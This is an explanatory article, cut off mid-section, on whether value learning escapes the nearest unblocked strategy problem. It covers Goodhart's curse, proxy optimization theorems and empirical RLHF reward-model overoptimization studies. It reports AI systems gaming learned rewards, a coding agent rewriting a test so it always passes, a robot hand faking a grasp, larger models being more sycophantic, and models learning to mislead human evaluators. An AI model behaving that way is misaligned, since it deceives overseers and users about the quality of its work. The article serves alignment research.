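# Does Value Learning Escape the Nearest Unblocked Strategy Problem?

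## What is the nearest unblocked strategy problem, and why might learning values solve it?

The nearest unblocked strategy problem is a difficulty that some AI safety researchers expect when designers try to make a goal-directed system safe by prohibition. If the designers forbid one harmful way of reaching the system's goal, the system turns to the most similar option that still serves the goal and that the prohibition doesn't cover. This nearest unblocked strategy often does much the same harm because it resembles what the designers ruled out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, described the problem in the mid-2010s on Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped found.

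One proposed solution is value learning, which is any method by which a system infers what people value from their behaviour, judgements or words, and acts on the result. Such a system would not depend on a list of prohibitions, because a harmful option would score badly by the inferred values. However, the inferred values may contain errors, and the system could exploit those errors just as it could exploit omissions from a list.

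### A system told to produce happiness

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI system whose only goal is human happiness, defined as a certain condition of human brains. At first the system is weak, and its best available plans are pleasant ones, such as organizing files, telling jokes and helping landladies take out the rubbish. The programmers like what they see and add computing power, which gives the system new options. The following rounds then begin (shortened here).

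1. The system plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and attach a penalty of 100 units of utility to any event that counts as the AI administering heroin to humans.
2. Cocaine becomes the best plan. The programmers penalize the other drugs on the legal schedules, and the system starts planning research into a happiness drug that appears on no schedule.
3. The programmers forbid the system to administer any psychoactive drug by force. It plans to build a separate machine that will do so and, once they have closed that route, to pay humans to do it.
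4. The programmers extend the ban to all involuntary drugging, whoever carries it out. The system plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.
5. The programmers penalize persuasion too, and the system goes back to the rubbish. All seems well until it becomes so capable that they can no longer edit its goal. It then finds a further option, which is to alter human brains so that they produce extreme quantities of their own opiates, and to keep the bodies alive.

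To see why this happens, suppose the system scores heroin at 100, cocaine at 98 and a good joke at 3. A penalty of 100 on heroin lowers its score to 0 but leaves cocaine at 98, far above the joke. More generally, let S<sub>i</sub> be the scoring rule in round i, x<sub>i</sub> the option that scores highest under it, and P<sub>i</sub> the penalty that the programmers write to exclude x<sub>i</sub>. The next rule is S<sub>i+1</sub> = S<sub>i</sub> − P<sub>i</sub>, which still contains whatever made x<sub>i</sub> score well. The system may behave acceptably for a while, but when its range of options widens again, the new highest-scoring option is likely to lie just outside what P<sub>i</sub> covers.

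When the programmers rule out the system's highest-ranked option, the next one takes its place, without any malice on the system's part. In an earlier version of the text on LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning and AI, Yudkowsky stresses that the system has no hidden liking for what the programmers are trying to exclude.

The story also assumes favorable conditions for the programmers, who see each plan before the system carries it out and can edit the goal in every round but the last. Yudkowsky grants that the ending might not be fatal if the system kept checking new plans with its users indefinitely, hid nothing and accepted every edit, but he advises against relying on that. The quiet period before the final round is the most troubling part of the example, because it means only that the next loophole was still out of reach, yet the programmers would naturally read it as success.

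### The three preconditions

Yudkowsky's argument that prohibitions fail in this way depends on three preconditions, so it does not apply to every prohibition. The most basic is that whatever leads the system's search to favor a prohibited option also leads it to favor similar ones. A system that selects actions by their consequences meets this condition, because if heroin leads to the goal, something close to heroin probably does as well.

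The domain must also be too rich for anyone to list every option similar to a forbidden one. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that a designer who forbids the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none has almost the same strategic role. Nobody can check every chemical, or every way to influence a person.

The final condition is that the system lacks an exact identification of what is valuable in the domain. Chess is far too complicated for people to list the good moves, yet chess programs do not need an endless series of patches, because the rules define exactly which final positions count as a win. A strong search in a rich domain does not cause the problem if the target is exactly right. Value learning might therefore solve the problem, because it tries to supply the missing identification without weakening the search or simplifying the world.

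Some evidence for the mechanism comes from outside the thought experiment. Yudkowsky notes that when a legislature outlaws a profitable practice, businesses that expect no penalty for obeying only the letter of the law very often switch to a similar practice that the statute narrowly misses. A reader commenting on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, an essay on the same problem, cites Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. When rule changes blocked some of its strategies, Eurisko found similar ones. These anecdotes make the mechanism credible, but they cannot show how often it would operate in a capable AI system or how much damage it would do.

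### Why the list never ends

"Make people happy, but not in some weird and worthless way" sounds simple to a person. Yudkowsky thinks it only seems simple because we have a single word for a complicated thing. "Poisonous" is one word, but no short chemical description separates the molecules that are safe to eat from those that aren't. He thinks "low-value" is the same kind of word.

This rests on a thesis that Yudkowsky sets out in Arbital's *Complexity of value*, that no short program could state what people want from the future if it had to be complete when written and could not consult people afterwards. Complexity here means algorithmic (or Kolmogorov) complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. To appeal to intuition, Yudkowsky cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life,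 health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure, a just distribution of goods and a good reputation. These do not seem to reduce to one another. A weak happiness maximizer might give people a little more freedom because freedom makes them slightly happier, but a powerful one would have better ways to make them happy and could drop freedom altogether.

The thesis has three parts:

- **Intrinsic complexity:** value consists of many independent facts, which no simple rule generates.
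- **Incompressibility:** attempts to reduce those facts to one principle, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure, fail.
- **Fragility:** a specification with a small part missing may secure almost none of the value, where one might have expected it to secure most.

LessWrong's *Complexity of value* illustrates the fragility of value with a telephone number. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach a person 90 per cent similar to the friend they were calling.

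The case for incompressibility is the weakest of the three. Yudkowsky argues from the general fact that most long strings of data can't be described much more briefly. That is true of strings picked at random, but human values come from evolution and culture, which may have left more regularity in them than chance would. He concedes that no central demonstration rules out every simple proposal. However, the nearest unblocked strategy problem doesn't depend on the strong version of the thesis. It requires only that the harmful options are too varied for designers to list in advance, which the happiness example makes plausible.

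### One instruction in place of every patch

If a system had a concept of "low-value" that covered everything of low value, its designers could tell it to pursue a goal while avoiding low-value ways of doing so. This one instruction would replace every patch. It would exclude heroin, cocaine, the undiscovered drug and the altered brains, including the cases nobody had thought of. Value learning is attractive because it might give a system such a concept, and Yudkowsky concludes that complex values call for it, or for some other method that refers the system back to human minds.

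The rule for learning human values could be simple even though the values are complex. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, observes that all the information needed to specify human values must in some sense already be inside human brains, so a short program might suffice if it could extract that information by observing people. He adds that nobody had proposed a satisfactory program of this kind, even in principle. Part of the difficulty is that people make mistakes, especially when asked about something complicated, so the signals they give are not a reliable standard of truth.

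The text that offers the single instruction also casts doubt on the most obvious way of teaching it. Designers could show the system many examples labelled "not the kind of thing we mean" and let it generalize. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that any set of examples made by people would cover all the ways an option can be bad. If no example depends on a certain distinction, the data don't settle how the system should treat it. He imagines people trying to teach a system what worthwhile happiness is. The system first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation and several sets of labelled data, it proposes a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and after more explanation, a human in a simulated world. The people then have to explain why relationships should be real. This is uncomfortably similar to the heroin story, except that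 the people add labelled examples instead of bans.

Yudkowsky expects factual learning to go better because reasoning about facts has a compact core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. A system that learns this core on some problems can apply it to very different ones. If values have no such core, a system's good answers to three kinds of moral question give little assurance that it will answer a fourth kind well. He wrote this before large language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human judgement in text, so his estimate of what examples can teach needs testing against newer evidence.

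Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked on training AI systems from human comparisons, raised a different objection in a comment below Yudkowsky's article on Arbital. He agreed that a system built to maximize X with an improvised penalty for some bad solutions looked "totally doomed", so he doubted that reasonable people would build one. He took the problem as an argument against giving a system any explicitly defined goal, with or without penalties. Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced systems would maximize anything over a rich space of options. He thought that they would, even if their designers had based them on human approval. If he is right, avoiding the crude design that Christiano criticized would not stop advanced systems from searching for loopholes.

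In a related exchange on Arbital, one commenter proposed turning almost all such difficulties into ordinary learning problems. For instance, people would reject plans with huge side effects, and the system would learn to avoid them. How hard each lesson is to learn would then be an empirical question. Yudkowsky replied that a small system might appear to have learned a concept perfectly because its test problems resembled its training problems, and that the decisive test might come only when people could no longer recover from a failure.

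### Three kinds of value learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a rule that scores situations and actions, from behaviour. In an example from *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an expert provides routes through a city, and the method looks for the reward function that best explains them, whereas simple imitation copies them. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, argued that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a record of what to do in each situation. But several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. If a driver avoids the motorway, the routes alone may not show whether the driver dislikes tolls or speed.

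Developers of language models commonly have people compare two outputs and choose the better one. A separate model learns to give the preferred output a higher score, and the developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. A system's learned value model is the part that scores outcomes or actions by inferred human values. In language-model training, it is usually called a reward model.

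An assistance game models a person and a machine that both aim to maximize the person's reward, which only the person knows at the start. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes it as an extension of inverse reinforcement learning in which the machine represents its uncertainty about the person's values and acts to reduce that uncertainty through interaction.

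### What people want, what the procedure defines, and what the system believes

All three methods can go wrong in two ways, which we can distinguish using three terms from Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*. The intended values, V, are what people actually want the system to pursue. The formal target, T, is the set of values the learning procedure, as built, would arrive at if it had all the evidence. The system acts on U, its current estimate of T.

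A shopping service might learn from a family's receipts what to order for them. V is what the family wants to have in the house. The designers have assumed that people buy what they want, so T is whatever the complete record of the family's purchases would show. U is the service's guess after three weeks. If a cousin who drinks oat milk was staying during those weeks, U will contain too much oat milk. Later receipts will correct this error, because it is a difference between U and T. But if the family also buys sweets on impulse at the till and wishes it didn't, every further receipt will strengthen the conclusion that the family wants sweets. This error is a difference between T and V, caused by the designers' false assumption.

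For any option x, the amount by which the system overrates it is the sum of the two errors:

U(x) − V(x) = [U(x) − T(x)] + [T(x) − V(x)]

Evidence can shrink only the first bracket, because T is by definition what the procedure would conclude from all the evidence. Either bracket can make a bad option look good, and strong optimization tends to select such options, a tendency Yudkowsky calls Goodhart's curse.

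The scheme assumes that V exists and is definite enough to compare with T. *The Specification Trap* draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to question this, arguing that if some human values are incommensurable, with no common scale on which to weigh them, there is no single true utility function for a machine to estimate. That would make T harder to get right, since any procedure that produces one scale would impose an order that people's values lack.

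Designers can still repair a gap between T and V by changing the procedure, for example by letting the family mark purchases it regrets. But they have to discover the false assumption themselves, because the service's own measure of success shows its predictions improving each time the family buys sweets.

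## How does optimization find the errors in a learned value model?

A system that acts on a learned value model takes whichever option the model scores highest. An option can score highest because people would value it or because the model overrates it, so picking the top score selects for both real value and overestimation. An error that was harmless when the model was only used to describe what people want can therefore determine what the system does.

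### Why the winning estimate is usually too high

Decision analysts described the basic effect first. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if no single estimate is biased. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate contains a random error that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, but whoever takes that option still gets 0. With thirty options, the gap grows to about two standard deviations, according to the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

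To see why this happens in general, let x\* be the option with the highest estimated value U, and let b be the option with the highest true value V.

average of U(x\*) ≥ average of U(b) = V(b) ≥ average of V(x\*)

The first step holds because x\* won, the second because the estimate of b is unbiased, and the third because no option has a higher true value than b. So the winner's estimated value is on average at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if the errors ever change which option wins.

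Disappointment does not necessarily mean harm, because a decision-maker who gets less than estimated may still have chosen the best option. In their correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values differ. When the values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision-maker still picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the choice is right 98 per cent of the time.

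### Ten options, five of them terrible

The harm appears when the errors are much larger for some options than for others. In Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky gives an example in which a system makes unbiased estimates of the value of ten options. Five are truly worth 10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are truly worth −20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100.

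On average, the best-looking good option scores about 12 and the best-looking bad option about 96, so the system picks a bad option about nine times in ten. Its choice is worth about −17 on average, compared with −5 for a random choice among the ten options.

More options make the outcome worse. With 500 of each kind, the two averages are about 16 and 284, and a bad option almost certainly wins. A more capable system can consider more plans, so with the same value model it would do more damage here, unless it knew how noisy each estimate was and marked down the noisiest ones. The same problem can arise when the system doesn't examine its options one by one. If training adjusts it step by step towards higher scores, each step follows the errors in the score along with the real value.

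The name "Goodhart's curse" combines the optimizer's curse with a maxim from economics. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the familiar version of the maxim, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The original optimizer's curse concerns random errors, which would shrink with more evidence. Goodhart's curse also covers errors that more evidence would not correct, such as the shopping service's mistake about sweets.

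### Loopholes with no ban beside them

In the heroin story, each new loophole lay just outside the latest ban. A learned value model contains no bans, so its loopholes are most likely to be where the training data were thin or where the model extrapolated badly from them.

Suppose the shopping service has hundreds of receipts for bread and one for a crate of champagne, from the week of a wedding. Its estimate of bread's value can't be far wrong, but its estimate for champagne rests on a single purchase and could be very wrong. If that estimate is too high, champagne goes to the top of the list and the family receives a crate every week, even though the service, like the happiness maximizer, isn't trying to cheat.

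A good value model handles the ordinary range of options without anyone having to think of them, which no list of bans does. But its errors are harder to predict than the gaps in a list. A programmer who has just forbidden heroin at least knows to check cocaine next, while designers have no similar clue to where a value model extrapolates badly, and some of its errors may concern options that no person has yet imagined.

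### When the highest estimate is still the best choice

Every learned value model contains errors, so if any error led to disaster, value learning would be hopeless. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody had convincingly worked out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. He cites a reader's counterexample in which true values and estimates are jointly normal and positively correlated, so choosing the highest estimate remains the best policy.

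If the whole error, X = U − V, is independent of V, and both are normal with mean 0 and equal variance, then an option with an estimate of 10 is worth 5 on average, and one with an estimate of 20 is worth 10. On average, the system gets half the value it estimated, but options with higher estimates are still better.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, extend this result to errors that depend on the true value. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance. If V and X are jointly normal with mean 0 and a is larger than b, then among options whose estimate exceeds a high threshold m

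average of V ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

which grows without limit as m rises. The correlation between estimate and true value within this top group fades towards zero, but the true value keeps climbing, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call the case "benign". Their condition that a exceeds b matters because it keeps a + c positive. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, so that errors are large and run strongly against true value, each extra point of estimate costs a quarter of a point of true value.

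The ten-option example is consistent with the benign result. Its errors are all normal, but they are fifty times larger for the bad options than for the good ones, so the estimates and true values aren't jointly normal. A learned value model is more likely to resemble this example, because its data cover ordinary situations far better than strange ones. If human values are as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, the strange options will also be mostly bad, and the worst options will have the largest errors.

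### Errors with heavy tails

Even when errors are independent of true value, the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, e<sup>tx</sup> × P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every positive t. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while the sizes of financial gains and losses are heavy-tailed.

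*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what this means for language models trained against a reward model. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far one probability distribution departs from another. They hope the penalty will keep the language model where the reward model is accurate.

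A penalty for diverging from the original model can fail to prevent the exploitation of reward errors when the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose the trained model behaves exactly like the original except that, with small probability c/t, it produces an output that the reward model scores above t. However large t is, these rare outputs add about c to the average reward, but the divergence from the original model shrinks towards zero as t grows. A model could therefore get a very high average reward with almost no penalty while being no more useful than before. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the original model. The conclusion about usefulness also requires true value to be light-tailed, but the errors need not be independent of true value.

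This result shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which might let true value grow too.

They also prove that weakening the penalty towards zero can make the expected true value of the best-scoring model grow without limit. This holds if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, true value has no upper limit, and the reward has a continuous distribution.

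The same split appears without any penalty, when a system keeps only options whose estimate exceeds a threshold and then raises the threshold. Here both results assume independence and a finite average for V:

- **Heavier errors:** the tail of X is subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy) and sufficiently heavier than the tail of V. The average true value of the selected options then falls back to the average over all options.
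- **Lighter errors:** the tail of X falls off faster than any exponential curve, and V has no upper limit. The average true value then grows without limit.

Intuitively, a very high sum of two independent quantities usually comes from one extreme value, most likely in the quantity with the heavier tail. With heavy-tailed errors, the search ends up selecting for error alone. Because the errors are independent of true value, the options it selects are no better or worse than a random draw. The search does active harm only if large errors are linked to bad options.

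In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, large errors tend to accompany low true values, and strong selection drives true value down to its minimum. True value falls faster when the tail of the error is somewhat lighter, so when error and value depend on each other, the weight of the tail is not enough to judge the danger.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and they ran an adversarial search for inputs with extreme rewards. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, and the search found no reward large enough to outweigh the divergence needed to obtain it. This is mildly reassuring, but they measured the tails of the reward, which make it likely but not certain that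 the errors are light-tailed. They also accept that independence probably fails in practice. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and a stronger optimizer would search more of them.

### Accurate on average, wrong at the top

Developers commonly judge a value model by its average error on examples held back from training. This test is sensible for a model that only predicts human judgements, but much less informative for one that a system will optimize, because optimization concentrates on the few options the model ranks highest, and those options may hardly affect the average.

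A value model can have a very small average error and still lead an optimizer to choose a terrible option. For example, a model might correctly score 999,999 options with true values between 0 and 1, but give a score of 2 to one more option whose true value is −100. The average error is about 0.0001, yet a system that picks the highest-scoring option will choose the terrible one every time. If the test examples left that option out, the model would show no errors in testing.

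El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a much stronger result. They construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of true value, so neither its average nor its typical size reveals the problem. Yet as selection tightens, the expected true value of the chosen options falls without limit. They drop the assumption that error is independent of true value and make the error's tail thickest where true value is lowest. This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't show that real value models resemble it.

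When error and true value are independent, the danger of optimizing the estimate depends on the tail of the error distribution. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimate and true value stay positively correlated until selection becomes extremely strict. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than true value has, the correlation turns negative among the top-scoring options.

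They also derive a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when estimates contain such errors. If estimates and true values have a correlation of 0.9 overall, choosing a group smaller than about the top half may be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to about the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of about 0.99995. Few measures of anything people care about come close to that correlation, and a capable planner selects far more strictly than the top 1 per cent.

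Optimizing against a learned reward also changes how a system acts, and therefore which situations it meets. A value model that was accurate in the training situations may not be accurate in the new ones, as Karwowski, Bai and colleagues point out in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

### When the model leaves something out

The errors discussed so far have been statistical. A value model can also fail because it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case with a model of a world with several valuable attributes and limited resources.

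One of their examples is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. They can measure the first two, so they build the proxy from those. As the system optimizes the proxy, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls, because the system takes attention and space away from diversity and well-being.

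Their general argument makes these assumptions:

- True utility is continuous and increases strictly with every attribute.
- A resource constraint limits which states are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of the resources.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The proxy is fixed, continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, and it omits at least one.
- The system keeps improving the proxy until it approaches the highest level possible.

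If the process settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest level in that state. Otherwise the system could reduce an omitted attribute further, use the freed resources to increase an included one, and raise the proxy.

Their main theorem adds a condition called compactness. For any level of utility, the states that the resources allow and that give people at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either undesirable or beyond the available resources. Under this condition, optimizing any such proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

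The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. The paper describes a world with two good things, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither can fall below 0, and the resource limit is 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If the world began with 3 of each, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, utility rises from 4 to 4.25, because the loss of beauty is limited to the 2 units the world began with. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to guarantee harm.

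The compactness condition is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Neth rescales the same example so that utility can't fall below a certain level. Compactness no longer holds, but the system still gives up all beauty for happiness, and people still end up worse off than they could have been.

He proposes two conditions in its place. Under "Minimal Balance", every best possible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum, so a state that maximizes the proxy can't be the best one. "Actual Balance" requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present. If both hold, fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This condition seems plausible for things like freedom or friendship, which most people have to some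 degree and would not give up completely. Neth's results cover only where optimization ends, not how soon the decline begins.

These theorems don't cover a learned value model that includes everything people care about but gets the weights wrong. In Neth's world, a proxy that gave beauty a tenth of its proper weight would lead to about 4.2 of happiness and 0.9 of beauty, a total of 5.05. That is better than 4.25 but well short of the best possible total, 6.64. A world that began with 3 of each, a total of 6, would still end up worse off.

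*The reverse Goodhart problem*, an essay on LessWrong, questions whether we should expect optimizing a proxy to lower true utility. If optimizing a proxy U eventually lowers true utility V, the same optimization raises another possible utility, 2U − V. U being a proxy therefore can't by itself explain why we expect harm, and the expectation must rest on something particular about human values. One commenter replies that 2U − V is defined in terms of the proxy, whereas a designer who picks a proxy because it matched true utility in the past has no reason to expect the match to last.

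Both points seem right. A lost correlation explains why optimization stops helping, but something else must cause a decline below the starting point. Neth's conditions provide such a cause, because people value several things that compete for the same resources.

### How common is the decline?

Karwowski and colleagues estimated how often optimizing a proxy eventually lowers the true reward in small simulated worlds, such as grids, branching trees and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as true and blended the two to produce proxies at different distances from it. They then optimized each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell, so the pattern can occur without being specially designed. This is weak evidence about how often it would occur with learned human values, since neither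 the rewards nor the worlds came from people. Results from trained language models are better evidence.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that limited data, limited models and imperfect training always leave a gap between what developers intend and what a system pursues, and that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will become harmful. The first claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish that the gap is harmful, which depends on the tails of the errors and on how the errors relate to true value. Developers who know neither of these things about their value model can't assume the gap is harmless either. The paper therefore calls for limiting how strongly developers optimize general-purpose systems. Mild optimization, in which a system settles for a good enough option and stops searching for the highest score, is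 a related remedy that weakens the search without correcting the values.

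## What has happened when real systems were optimized against learned human preferences?

In the main experiments on language models, optimizing against learned preferences first raised the true score and then lowered it, although the decline was less severe with larger reward models and more data. Most of these experiments used another model in place of people. Cases involving real human approval are closer to the question but harder to interpret.

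### From comparisons to a score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit the reward model r to people's choices between two outputs, y and y′, for the same prompt, on the assumption that

probability that a person prefers y to y′ = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(y) − r(y′))</sup>)

This formula is called the Bradley–Terry model. If y scores 1 point more than y′, the model predicts that people will choose y 73 per cent of the time, and with a 3-point lead, 95 per cent. Training adjusts r to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

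The next step is to train the language model against these scores. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models obtain high rewards without doing what their developers intended, give the standard objective as

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the original model

where λ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. It writes n outputs, and the developers keep the one with the highest reward. This is the same selection that produces the optimizer's curse, with the n outputs as the options.

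### The true score rises and then falls

Researchers need to know the true value of a model's outputs to tell whether optimization has gone too far, but collecting enough human judgements is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the resulting outputs with the gold model.

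As optimization continued, the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and R the average gain in gold score. These formulas fitted the results well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much true value the optimization gains early on, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.2. Best-of-n then works best when n is about 1,400. At an n of about 200 billion, the chosen output would be no better on average than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after looking at data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a fit made after the fact.

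If the proxy's errors and the true scores are independent and normally distributed, the errors can slow the rise but can't cause the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the training data. For example, the longer answer might be better in every comparison the proxy learned from. Optimization would then produce answers longer than any of these, past the point where extra length helps. In other experiments with the same setup, they had seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. This fits the expectation that a learned value model's loopholes lie where it has little training data.

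Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimization and reached a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. With fewer, the proxies did little better than chance.

Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence and exploited the proxy to about the same extent, though the larger model gained less because it started from a better position. This is mildly reassuring if one expects more capable systems to find more errors in the proxy, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and both models are tiny by current standards.

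Penalizing divergence from the original model stopped the optimization earlier, but it didn't improve the true score at a given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

In these experiments, the gold model's scores define the intended values. The results therefore cover errors that arise because the proxy is too small or was trained on too few comparisons, but not errors that arise because people's choices misrepresent what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A gold model can't reproduce that kind of failure, because whatever it scores highly is good by definition.

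The curves also describe the effects of optimization through training or sampling, whereas the nearest unblocked strategy problem concerns an agent that searches for plans. Best-of-n comes closest to such a search, since it picks the highest-scoring of up to 60,000 responses. But the language model might ordinarily have written any of those responses, while a capable planner could construct one that would almost never turn up by chance. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

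### What later work confirmed and revised

A study from September 2026 asks how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, begin with an idealized case in which the true scores of outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence and p the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt, they prove that

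gain in true score ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Whichever is scarcer, data or permitted divergence, limits the gain. M comparisons can involve at most 2M outputs and provide no information about the rest, so no method can do better on average than picking the best of those 2M. The best of n normal draws improves very slowly as n grows. With p = 1 and no limit on divergence, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4.

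Aouad and colleagues then ran a larger version of the 2022 experiment. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and they varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest true score each proxy could support grew roughly with the square root of log M, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

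This makes more data a weak remedy, at least for comparisons collected in the same way. But the theorem does not predict the fall after the peak. When Aouad and colleagues construct a case that comes close to the limit, the proxy gives each output its expected true score given the data. Further optimization against such a proxy would neither help nor harm. The decline in practice therefore comes from reward models that extrapolate badly, so better reward models could reduce it. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences and with actual training of the language model as future work.

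Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these direct methods, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for true value. The study also tested a correction that discourages long answers, which changed the trade-off between quality and divergence, but quality still declined, possibly more than before. Like the ban on heroin, the correction is a patch, and the result suggests that length was only one of the errors that training could exploit.

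Wang and colleagues report partial remedies from several other groups. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback during optimization slows the decline, but each further round helps less. Gao and colleagues had made a similar prediction that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the optimization into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final true score, so going from four rounds to eight adds no more than going from one to two. Combining several reward models also reduces the decline. Reward models that reason in writing before giving a score do better than others on test comparisons, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once developers optimize a language model against them.

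The experiments show that the eventual decline is common with the reward models researchers have tested, but the survey overstates this when it calls the decline "a structural guarantee". Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value don't produce a decline, and β falls as reward models grow.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish exploiting a learned judge from tampering with the environment, as when a coding agent rewrites a software test so that it always passes. Tampering has become more important as developers train models to act on their own, but it is weaker evidence about value learning. A person wrote the test by hand, and its gaps are like the gaps in a list of prohibitions. An agent exploiting them doesn't show that a standard learned from people would have similar gaps.

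Direct evidence about learned judges is weaker for the most capable models. The survey describes tests of twelve leading models in which the larger ones were more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at inferring what a user already believes. We would expect this result if training had exploited people's liking for agreement, but the tests compare finished models, so they can't show which part of training was responsible.

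### Models that convinced their evaluators

When the learned standard is human approval, a model can raise its score by being right or by seeming right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training leads models to merely seem right in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks and asked people to judge the outputs from before and after training.

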